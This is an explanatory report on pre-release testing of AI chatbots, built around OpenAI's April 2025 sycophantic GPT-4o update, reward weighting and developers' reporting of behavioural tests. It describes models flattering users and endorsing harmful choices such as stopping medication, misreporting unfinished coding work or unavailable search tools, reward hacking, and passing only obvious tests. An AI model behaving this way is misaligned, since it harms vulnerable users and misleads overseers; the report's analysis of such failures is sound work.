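# Why AI models are released without tests for behavioural failures such as sycophancy, and what failure-mode brainstorming can add

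## What is checked before an AI model is released, and what is a behavioural failure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to people. Their developers release new versions every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and staff test each one first. Most of this testing has examined how capable the model is and whether it would help someone who means harm. Developers have checked less consistently how a model treats ordinary users who mean no harm. It may flatter them, agree with false claims, or encourage them to rely on it too much, and companies have found some of these faults only after release. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed some of their worst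 ideas.

### How a chatbot is made, and why its manner shifts

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated as training data. A pre-trained model can continue almost any passage but is not yet much of an assistant, and post-training turns it into one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's scoring systems rate them, and training makes higher-rated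 replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Those scores are the reward signals. One may reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users liked it. The developer decides how much each counts, and these weights can change which reply training favours. In an invented example, a frank reply earns 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply to the same question earns 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody has added a reward for it.

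People lean slightly towards agreeable answers. According to *PARROT* (2025), a paper on sycophancy testing, an earlier analysis of roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of replies found that matching the user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being chosen by about 6%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences at Meta. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often widest where agreement was the right response anyway.

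A reward intended for one setting can change a model's behaviour in others. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this largely to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instruction. Developers reuse model-written replies as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit encouraged by one reward can end up in later training data. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because its training began before anyone had found the cause.

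A new version usually contains many changes at once. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often combining adjustments that staff had tested separately, so the tests could not show how the adjustments interacted. A model's behaviour can also change without retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, as a memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, an increase that a developer testing only the bare model would miss.

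### The stages of release review

Companies arrange their checks differently, and the same test may appear under more than one name. The usual sequence looks roughly like this.

| Check | What the developer wants to know | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | How many problems with known answers does the model get right? | Staff, and the public when the developer publishes scores |
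| Offline evaluation | How does the model reply to a fixed or simulated set of conversations? | Staff; outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish |
| Safety evaluation | Does it refuse to help people who intend harm, and respond safely to a user in crisis? | Staff and senior decision-makers; for major launches, readers of the system card, the developer's public report on tests and risks |
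| Red teaming | Can a determined tester make it misbehave? | The testers, who may be outsiders, and the developer; often a summary in the system card |
| Spot check | Does it seem right to experienced staff who talk with it freely? | The staff who took part and whoever hears their impressions |
| A/B test | Do real users rate or use the new version more than the old one? | Staff, as aggregate figures |
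| Launch decision | Is the evidence good enough to release? | Company leadership; the public learns the outcome |

Capability benchmarks are the most familiar of these checks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A benchmark is therefore set up to elicit the model's best performance, with a clear question and a score for the right answer. Offline evaluations are broader. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

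Safety evaluations cover risks ranging from suicide to weapons. For the gravest risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house, but outside evaluators also tested versions of the model, and their input informed the launch decision. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from four outside organisations inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

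Spot checks and A/B tests are the stages where people use the model in something like normal conversation. A spot check produces a handful of informed impressions that depend a good deal on taste. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks" and assigns them to model designers who know its rules for model behaviour well. An A/B test collects data from many more people but hardly explains their reactions. Staff can see that people gave the new version more thumbs-up ratings or came back to it more often, but not whether its advice was any good, because people may well give a thumbs-up to bad advice that is pleasantly worded.

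### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what harm follows

In a hypothetical example, a woman plans to put her savings into a soup shop. She has budgeted for 200 customers a day on a street where about 60 people walk past. She pastes the plan into a chatbot, adds that she has dreamed of this for years, and asks what it thinks.

A tester could measure the model's capability to spot the problem by giving it the same plan with no personal story and telling it to look for errors. To measure its tendency to mention the problem unprompted after a hopeful introduction like hers, the tester would need to try many such plans and introductions. Whether the reply harms her depends on what happens next. She may read the praise, sign a lease and lose her money, or her brother may look at the budget that evening and talk her out of it, but the chatbot's reply is equally bad in both cases.

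Mixing these up leads to the wrong repair. A model that cannot compare 200 with 60 needs better arithmetic rather than training in candour, but better arithmetic won't help if the model finds the mistake under neutral questioning and doesn't tell the owner. For this reason, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses a model's agreement with false claims only where the model answers a neutral question correctly. Harm depends on many factors outside the model, including who is asking, what is at stake and how many people receive similar replies. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, a figure cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). At that scale, a fault that harms only a small share of the people who encounter it can still harm many people.

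Researchers often call a tendency a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the line in everyday words: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it *tends* to do. The two also behave differently under measurement, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out how. The standard model of a capability test gives the probability of success as

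$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. A system can therefore fail by having too little of the tendency or too much. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average, at 15 dollars. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of 500 dollars, and an overcautious one takes the 10.

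Their experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and predictions improved when the researchers combined propensities with capabilities. They did not test sycophancy, though they list it as a propensity. The hill shape fits it well, because a model that finds fault with every business plan is no better an adviser than one that praises them all. Anthropic saw a mild version of this trade-off with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much.

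A *behavioural failure mode* is a specific, recurring way in which a model acts badly towards users or others, whatever its level of skill. It must be specific so that a tester knows what to look for. "Bad attitude" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether a model praises a business plan without mentioning a fatal error that it can identify when asked neutrally. A single odd reply doesn't count, since any of these models will produce one now and then. Other examples are fostering emotional dependence and telling a user that a task is finished when it is not.

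### Sycophancy and its forms

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the fault as *inappropriate* agreement, meaning agreement where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a rule, under which a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope. The reply moves towards that cue. In doing so, the reply sacrifices some honesty or care, for instance by dropping a needed correction. The soup-shop owner's mention of her dream is a cue. A reply that warmly acknowledges the dream and then points to the 60 passers-by meets the first condition and perhaps the second,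 but it is not sycophantic because it sacrifices neither honesty nor care. An equally warm reply that leaves out the passers-by meets all three. A simple fact check can miss sycophancy because a sycophantic reply need not contain a false statement.

The behaviour takes several forms:

- **Agreeing with false claims.** A user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model concurs, an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. More quietly, a model may accept a false assumption inside a question and build its answer on it.
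- **Giving way under pushback.** The model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model changes its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes tests that apply such pressure over several turns, in which models often adopt the user's error and then compound it. Changing an answer because the user has supplied better evidence is ordinary good sense, as Li and colleagues point out.
- **Unearned praise.** The model calls a weak essay brilliant, or its author. Praise and agreement can come apart, since a reply may correct the sum and still tell the user how gifted he is. A test for one will not necessarily catch the other.
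- **Validating harmful plans or beliefs.** Often no fact is in dispute here. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, human commenters frequently say yes. Models of the GPT-4 class tended to offer empathy and pass over the wrongdoing, according to research that *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) reviews. Higher stakes make this the most worrying form. Georgetown Law records users' reports that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

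OpenAI had already written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. For critiques of a user's work, the Spec recommends acting like "a firm sounding board", as quoted by Georgetown Law. But a written rule has no effect on a release unless somebody checks for compliance and a bad result has consequences.

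### Tests that a company tracks and tests that can stop a release

Suppose a developer measures how often its model praises hopeless business plans, and the rate rises from 8% in the current version to 14% in the new one. (These figures are invented.) If the company only tracks the rate, someone records the increase and may open a research project, but the launch goes ahead. If the company has made the test blocking, with a limit of 10%, the release waits until engineers bring the rate down to the limit or someone with the authority grants an exception. The same test can be used either way, depending on what the company decided beforehand to do about a bad result.

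Developers have tended to let the results of tests for severe misuse block a release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. In 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Developers have more often reported the results of behavioural tests without making release depend on them. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in the earlier Claude Opus 5, though less than in two other recent models. The company published the finding and released the model.

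In May 2025, OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. It then committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough proxy or its testers' judgement.

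## How did a sycophantic version of GPT-4o pass its release tests in April 2025?

OpenAI made that commitment a week after it finished rolling out an update that had done well on nearly all of its checks. One group of testers had doubts, but the company launched the update anyway. Most of the public record comes from two posts by OpenAI and a *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

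### The March version and the April candidates

ChatGPT was flattering people before the April update. On 27 March, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, known internally as GG, which its release notes described as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported on 22 April that Reddit users had complained that this version was relentlessly chipper and didn't push back on even their worst ideas. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, had already said in February that it wanted to get rid of "empty praise". In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders also received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into it.

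For the next update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests went on to A/B tests with real users, where one called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the return rate had by then become an important measure for his product team.

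The Model Behavior team also spot-checked HH and thought it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI weighed this impression against the A/B results and chose to launch.

### The release and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The three-sentence release note covered memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. By Saturday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying'* (2025), Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix.

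Over the weekend, users posted many examples of the sycophancy on social media. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, reported that the writer Tim Urban felt like Mark Twain after pasting in some chapters of his manuscript. In a more serious case, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Georgetown Law records that when another user wrote of having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

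Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's first message. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt from the model before and after the change, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets the two versions side by side. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The new one, quoted in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

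Changing a model's prompt is quick but leaves the trained model as it was. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said at the time that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, toggling features will not undo it. OpenAI wrote that the new prompt had dealt with much of the problem, but on Monday 28 April it also began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

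That earlier version was GG, which OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described as having "more balanced behavior". But on Sunday night Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post reprinted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025). Going back further would have undone the March gains in mathematics, science and coding, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI did not want to lose. So the rollback removed the worst version and restored one that users had already criticised for the same fault. GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

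HH was available to the general public for less than a week, so it is hard to separate its harm from that of other versions of ChatGPT. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. That count covers all versions of ChatGPT, and some of the troubling conversations began before HH existed.

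### What changed in training

In its first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its second post, on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

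The invented replies from the previous section show how this can happen. The frank reply earned 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, the flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose accuracy starts with 80% of the weight and a developer is considering two changes, each of which would shift ten percentage points from accuracy to approval. With either change alone, accuracy keeps 70%, and the frank reply still wins:

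$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.69$$

With both changes, accuracy falls to 60%, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70. This happens whenever accuracy is below 62.5%. An engineer who tested each change separately would have found no problem.

OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, and it reported no experiment that removed one change at a time to see whether the flattery stopped. It said only that each change "may have played a part". Employees gave the *Times* much the same diagnosis, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but they were probably describing the same internal inquiry, so this is not independent confirmation. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can quantify how much.

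Part of the flattery may also have come from the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers. If OpenAI was already doing this by March, it would help to explain why people found GG sycophantic before the thumbs signal was added.

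### How the update got past each check

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but OpenAI admitted that none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. It said it was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but that this research was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had a rule against sycophancy, with worked examples. In one, from the version dated two weeks before the launch, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. OpenAI marks a purely admiring reply as a violation because it does not mention that the poem breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A tester could have collected a few hundred flawed poems, essays and business plans and counted how often the model mentioned the flaw. Anthropic had developed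 an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. According to the *Times*, OpenAI was developing its own evaluations, but they were not ready in time for HH.

The blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than ordinary users who want reassurance, such as a man who wants to hear that his cafe will succeed. OpenAI also tested replies to questions about suicide and health, but a model may answer a direct question about medication well and still congratulate someone who mentions having stopped taking theirs. Red teaming probably played little part, if any, because OpenAI reserves it for frontier models and risky new product features, and had expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

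The A/B test gave the most misleading reassurance, because a flattering model can do well on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had also rewarded the model for the kind of reply that earns a thumbs-up, so a good result on a test that counted thumbs-ups was less informative than it looked.

Test users liked a model that the public mocked within days. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", after the 1985 recipe that beat the old one in taste tests but prompted a public backlash. On this view, people prefer a flattering answer in a single comparison but tire of flattery when they get it all day. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking HH, and the complaints may have come from a vocal minority. In that case the A/B test measured popularity correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat popularity as evidence that the model was good for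 people. OpenAI has not released the data needed to distinguish these explanations, and both may be partly true.

The spot check was the only stage that picked up the problem, but it had no score and no agreed threshold for delaying a launch. OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert ...". It launched the update because test users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. It is still not public who made the decision, and Georgetown Law lists this as an open question.

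### What did the testers say before the launch?

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, and the article places this before the launch decision.

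Both accounts could be literally true. Staff might have discussed sycophancy by name in the channel while the formal feedback on HH mentioned only tone, and one tester may class excessive validation as a matter of style where another calls it sycophancy. The difference matters because in OpenAI's account the company misjudged a vague unease, whereas in the employees' account the people whose job was to judge the model's manner had correctly identified the fault and the company released the model anyway.

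OpenAI's post is good evidence for what the company admits in it, since a company has little reason to invent a missing test or to pretend that it overruled its own experts. The post is less reliable on how specific the warnings were, because a vague warning is less embarrassing to have ignored and OpenAI published none of the testers' notes. The *Times* article relies on insiders, and agreement among three of them makes it likely that the channel existed. But the article appeared seven months after the event and quotes no messages from the channel, so it cannot establish who read them or whether the warning reached the people who approved the launch. Altman's remark about glazing is suggestive, though he may have been responding to the first complaints.

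The messages could resolve this question. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers its records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### What OpenAI promised, and what its critics said

Besides letting behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, OpenAI said in the post of 2 May 2025 that it would:

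- explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version and comment on it before launch;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments;
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
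- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

In the first post, OpenAI had also said it planned to weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. It didn't promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and it warned that its evaluations would never catch everything. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. However, its staff had argued as far back as 2020 about emotionally vulnerable users of the companion app Replika.

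Outside critics mostly welcomed the second post. Willison, who had found the first one "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. Georgetown Law was more critical, placing the launch in a year when OpenAI had dissolved one safety team, lost many of its safety researchers and, according to the *Financial Times*, cut the time and resources for safety testing. None of this shows that HH in particular received less testing than earlier updates, though the timing is suggestive. A larger staff would not have run a sycophancy test either, because OpenAI had never added one to its release process.

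The most specific criticism came from Steven Adler, who had once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. Before the rollback, he told Goldman that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". After the second post, he wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the model was now fixed. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, doubted that a quick repair would be enough, because fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how developers train their models. Adler worried that a developer who trains a model not to flatter may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass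 a test made up of obvious cases, such as flawed haiku and soggy cereal cafes.

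## Which behavioural tests do developers report today, and which does the law require?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI and its competitors now test for sycophancy before every release. Most of the evidence is what the companies choose to publish, and the researchers who have surveyed those publications were usually counting something other than sycophancy tests.

### What the surveys count

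Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists the benchmark results that developers reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It covers nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for "responsible AI", a broad label for safety, fairness, privacy and similar concerns. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results, and 3 of those 5 were for Claude Opus 4.5.

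None of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks tests for sycophancy. BBQ tests for social bias and SimpleQA for factual errors, while WMDP and Cybench measure capabilities, namely dangerous knowledge and hacking skill. MakeMePay, in which one model tries to talk another into handing over money, is probably the closest to this topic. A developer's in-house sycophancy test, however good, would not count here. Stanford HAI also points out that companies run internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. An empty cell therefore means that there is no comparable public figure, though the developer may well have run a test.

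A much larger survey has a similar gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The researchers scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to interpret. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items to check consistency, and the team interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

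The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, which is below the score for a vague mention, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is of limited use because the researchers found most third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects. A paper on bias entered the sample because it tested for bias, so it could hardly score 0, whereas a developer's launch report was included whether or not it mentioned bias. The gap held for all seven subjects in a regression that controlled for provider, country and region, but the regression can't correct for how the papers were chosen.

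The scores are also a poor guide to which company tests behaviour best. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Zeros for environmental costs and moderation labour explain much of Anthropic's low average, and it scored slightly higher than OpenAI on sensitive content. Sycophancy and emotional reliance are not among the seven subjects. Reuel and colleagues covered only properties that a developer can assess without knowing how people will use the model, and left effects such as trust to a separate kind of evaluation.

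They found that some companies had come to report less over time. Meta published substantial bias evaluations with its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release. The quarterly averages are noisy, though. In the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released HH, the average for 22 models was 0.28, the lowest since early 2022. In the next quarter it was 0.66, for 11 models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, also fell in 2025, from 58 to 40, according to Stanford HAI.

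*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. All three surveys found that developers report capabilities far more consistently than safety, and this is fairly convincing because the surveys used different samples and scoring. None of them counted sycophancy tests, so we can't tell from their figures what share of developers run one.

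Outside researchers have tested some of the behaviours that the launch reports leave out. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts from users who treat a chatbot as a companion. Across the four models tested, replies that reinforced the attachment were more common than replies that set boundaries. Some reinforcing replies agreed with the user when they shouldn't have, and others steered the user away from other relationships. The balance differed between developers, which suggests it depends partly on their design choices. The results of such tests can embarrass a company, but outsiders usually run them after a model's release.

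### What a current system card reports

System cards are a better place to look for tests of specific behaviours such as sycophancy. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released three months after the company promised to start testing, included evaluations of both sycophancy and deception.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is far longer than most and has appendices on two cheaper models and on Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. It has no section on sycophancy and describes no separate test for it in the main text or the appendices, though related behaviours do appear.

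| Behaviour | What OpenAI reports testing | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No separate test described | None |
| Emotional reliance | Long simulated conversations; another test for users under 18 | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both |
| Support for delusions | No separate test described, though simulated conversations about mental health may cover it | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health as a whole |
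| Deception of users | False claims about coding work; failure to admit that a search tool is unavailable | About a quarter and a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rates |

The simulated conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user reacts to what the model says, so the exchange can drift over many turns, as real ones do. OpenAI reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. That percentage can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose 95% of messages comply and a conversation contains 20 of them. If violations were independent, the chance of at least one in the conversation would be

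$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower this figure, but a percentage of messages doesn't show how many conversations contained one. OpenAI also made the conversations deliberately difficult, so the results don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

Astra improved on these simulated conversations, but the cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as the models they replaced, with no statistically significant differences.

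The deception tests are the most detailed of the behavioural ones. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final answer admits this. In an updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. Both ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI includes in its products to discourage this behaviour. The test covers everyday honesty, since someone who asks for the latest advice on a medicine needs to know that the model couldn't look it up. It isn't quite a test of sycophancy, because the user hasn't expressed any belief or hope for the model to flatter.

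### Could a bad result have stopped the launch?

Behavioural tests and tests for severe misuse differ most clearly in what OpenAI says about a bad result. In one of its biology evaluations, the model has to troubleshoot virology experiments. Experts at the 80th percentile score about 31%, so OpenAI uses that score as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 55.78%. It also passed the thresholds on two of three similar tests once refusals counted as correct answers. Because of these results, OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology, which brings extra safeguards. Readers can see how the scores led to the safeguards and can dispute the reasoning.

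For emotional reliance, the only reported result is that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it runs its tests of challenging user requests without outer safeguards to make sure the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", so it evidently has a bar, but it doesn't say what it is. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak substitute for a stated bar. In April 2025 the predecessor was GG, which users were already calling a flatterer, so an update could have been slightly less sycophantic than GG and still bad.

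OpenAI describes one set of behavioural tests as blocking. Astra had to go through these "blocking alignment evaluations" before employees could widely use it as a coding agent. The company introduced them, along with other controls, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after concluding that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking. It doesn't list which tests could block the model or what counted as a pass. A high rate of deceiving users might have been enough to block it, but the tests applied to internal use and were meant to keep a powerful agent from doing damage inside and outside the company. For the public launch, OpenAI describes a formal decision by its leadership on whether the safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber risks were sufficient. It describes no comparable decision about how the model behaves towards users, although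 in May 2025 it had promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch.

The outside evaluators examined biology, hacking, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), sabotage, strategic deception, and whether monitors could follow the model's reasoning. None of the external evaluations in the card tested flattery or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which lists the seven most important things to know about the launch, doesn't mention either.

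OpenAI may still have tested Astra for sycophancy, since it had such a test for GPT-5 and it would be odd to discard it. The company might have folded the test into a broader evaluation, or left the results out of the Astra card because they were unremarkable. But readers of the card cannot rule out that OpenAI released the model without a sycophancy test, as it did in April 2025. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it uses to decide on a release. The Astra card lists many of them, but it includes no benchmark for sycophancy and no pass mark for the other behaviours towards users.

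Other developers emphasise different subjects in their reports. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which reviews documents from late 2025, singles out Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 for its detail on subjects such as risks from agents, alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers didn't intend. It highlights training data, architecture, sustainability and safety evaluations for Google's Gemini 3. It mentions sycophancy only for GPT-5, but its summaries are short, so an omission is weak evidence that a developer didn't cover the subject. Anthropic has measured sycophancy in later models, including Claude Sonnet 5, for which it also reported on wet-blanket replies.

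Some releases have no system card of their own. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had only a brief release note.

### Laws written for catastrophes

One developer told Reuel and colleagues that social impact evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Regulation has so far required little testing of everyday behaviour, because the main laws on advanced models are about disasters.

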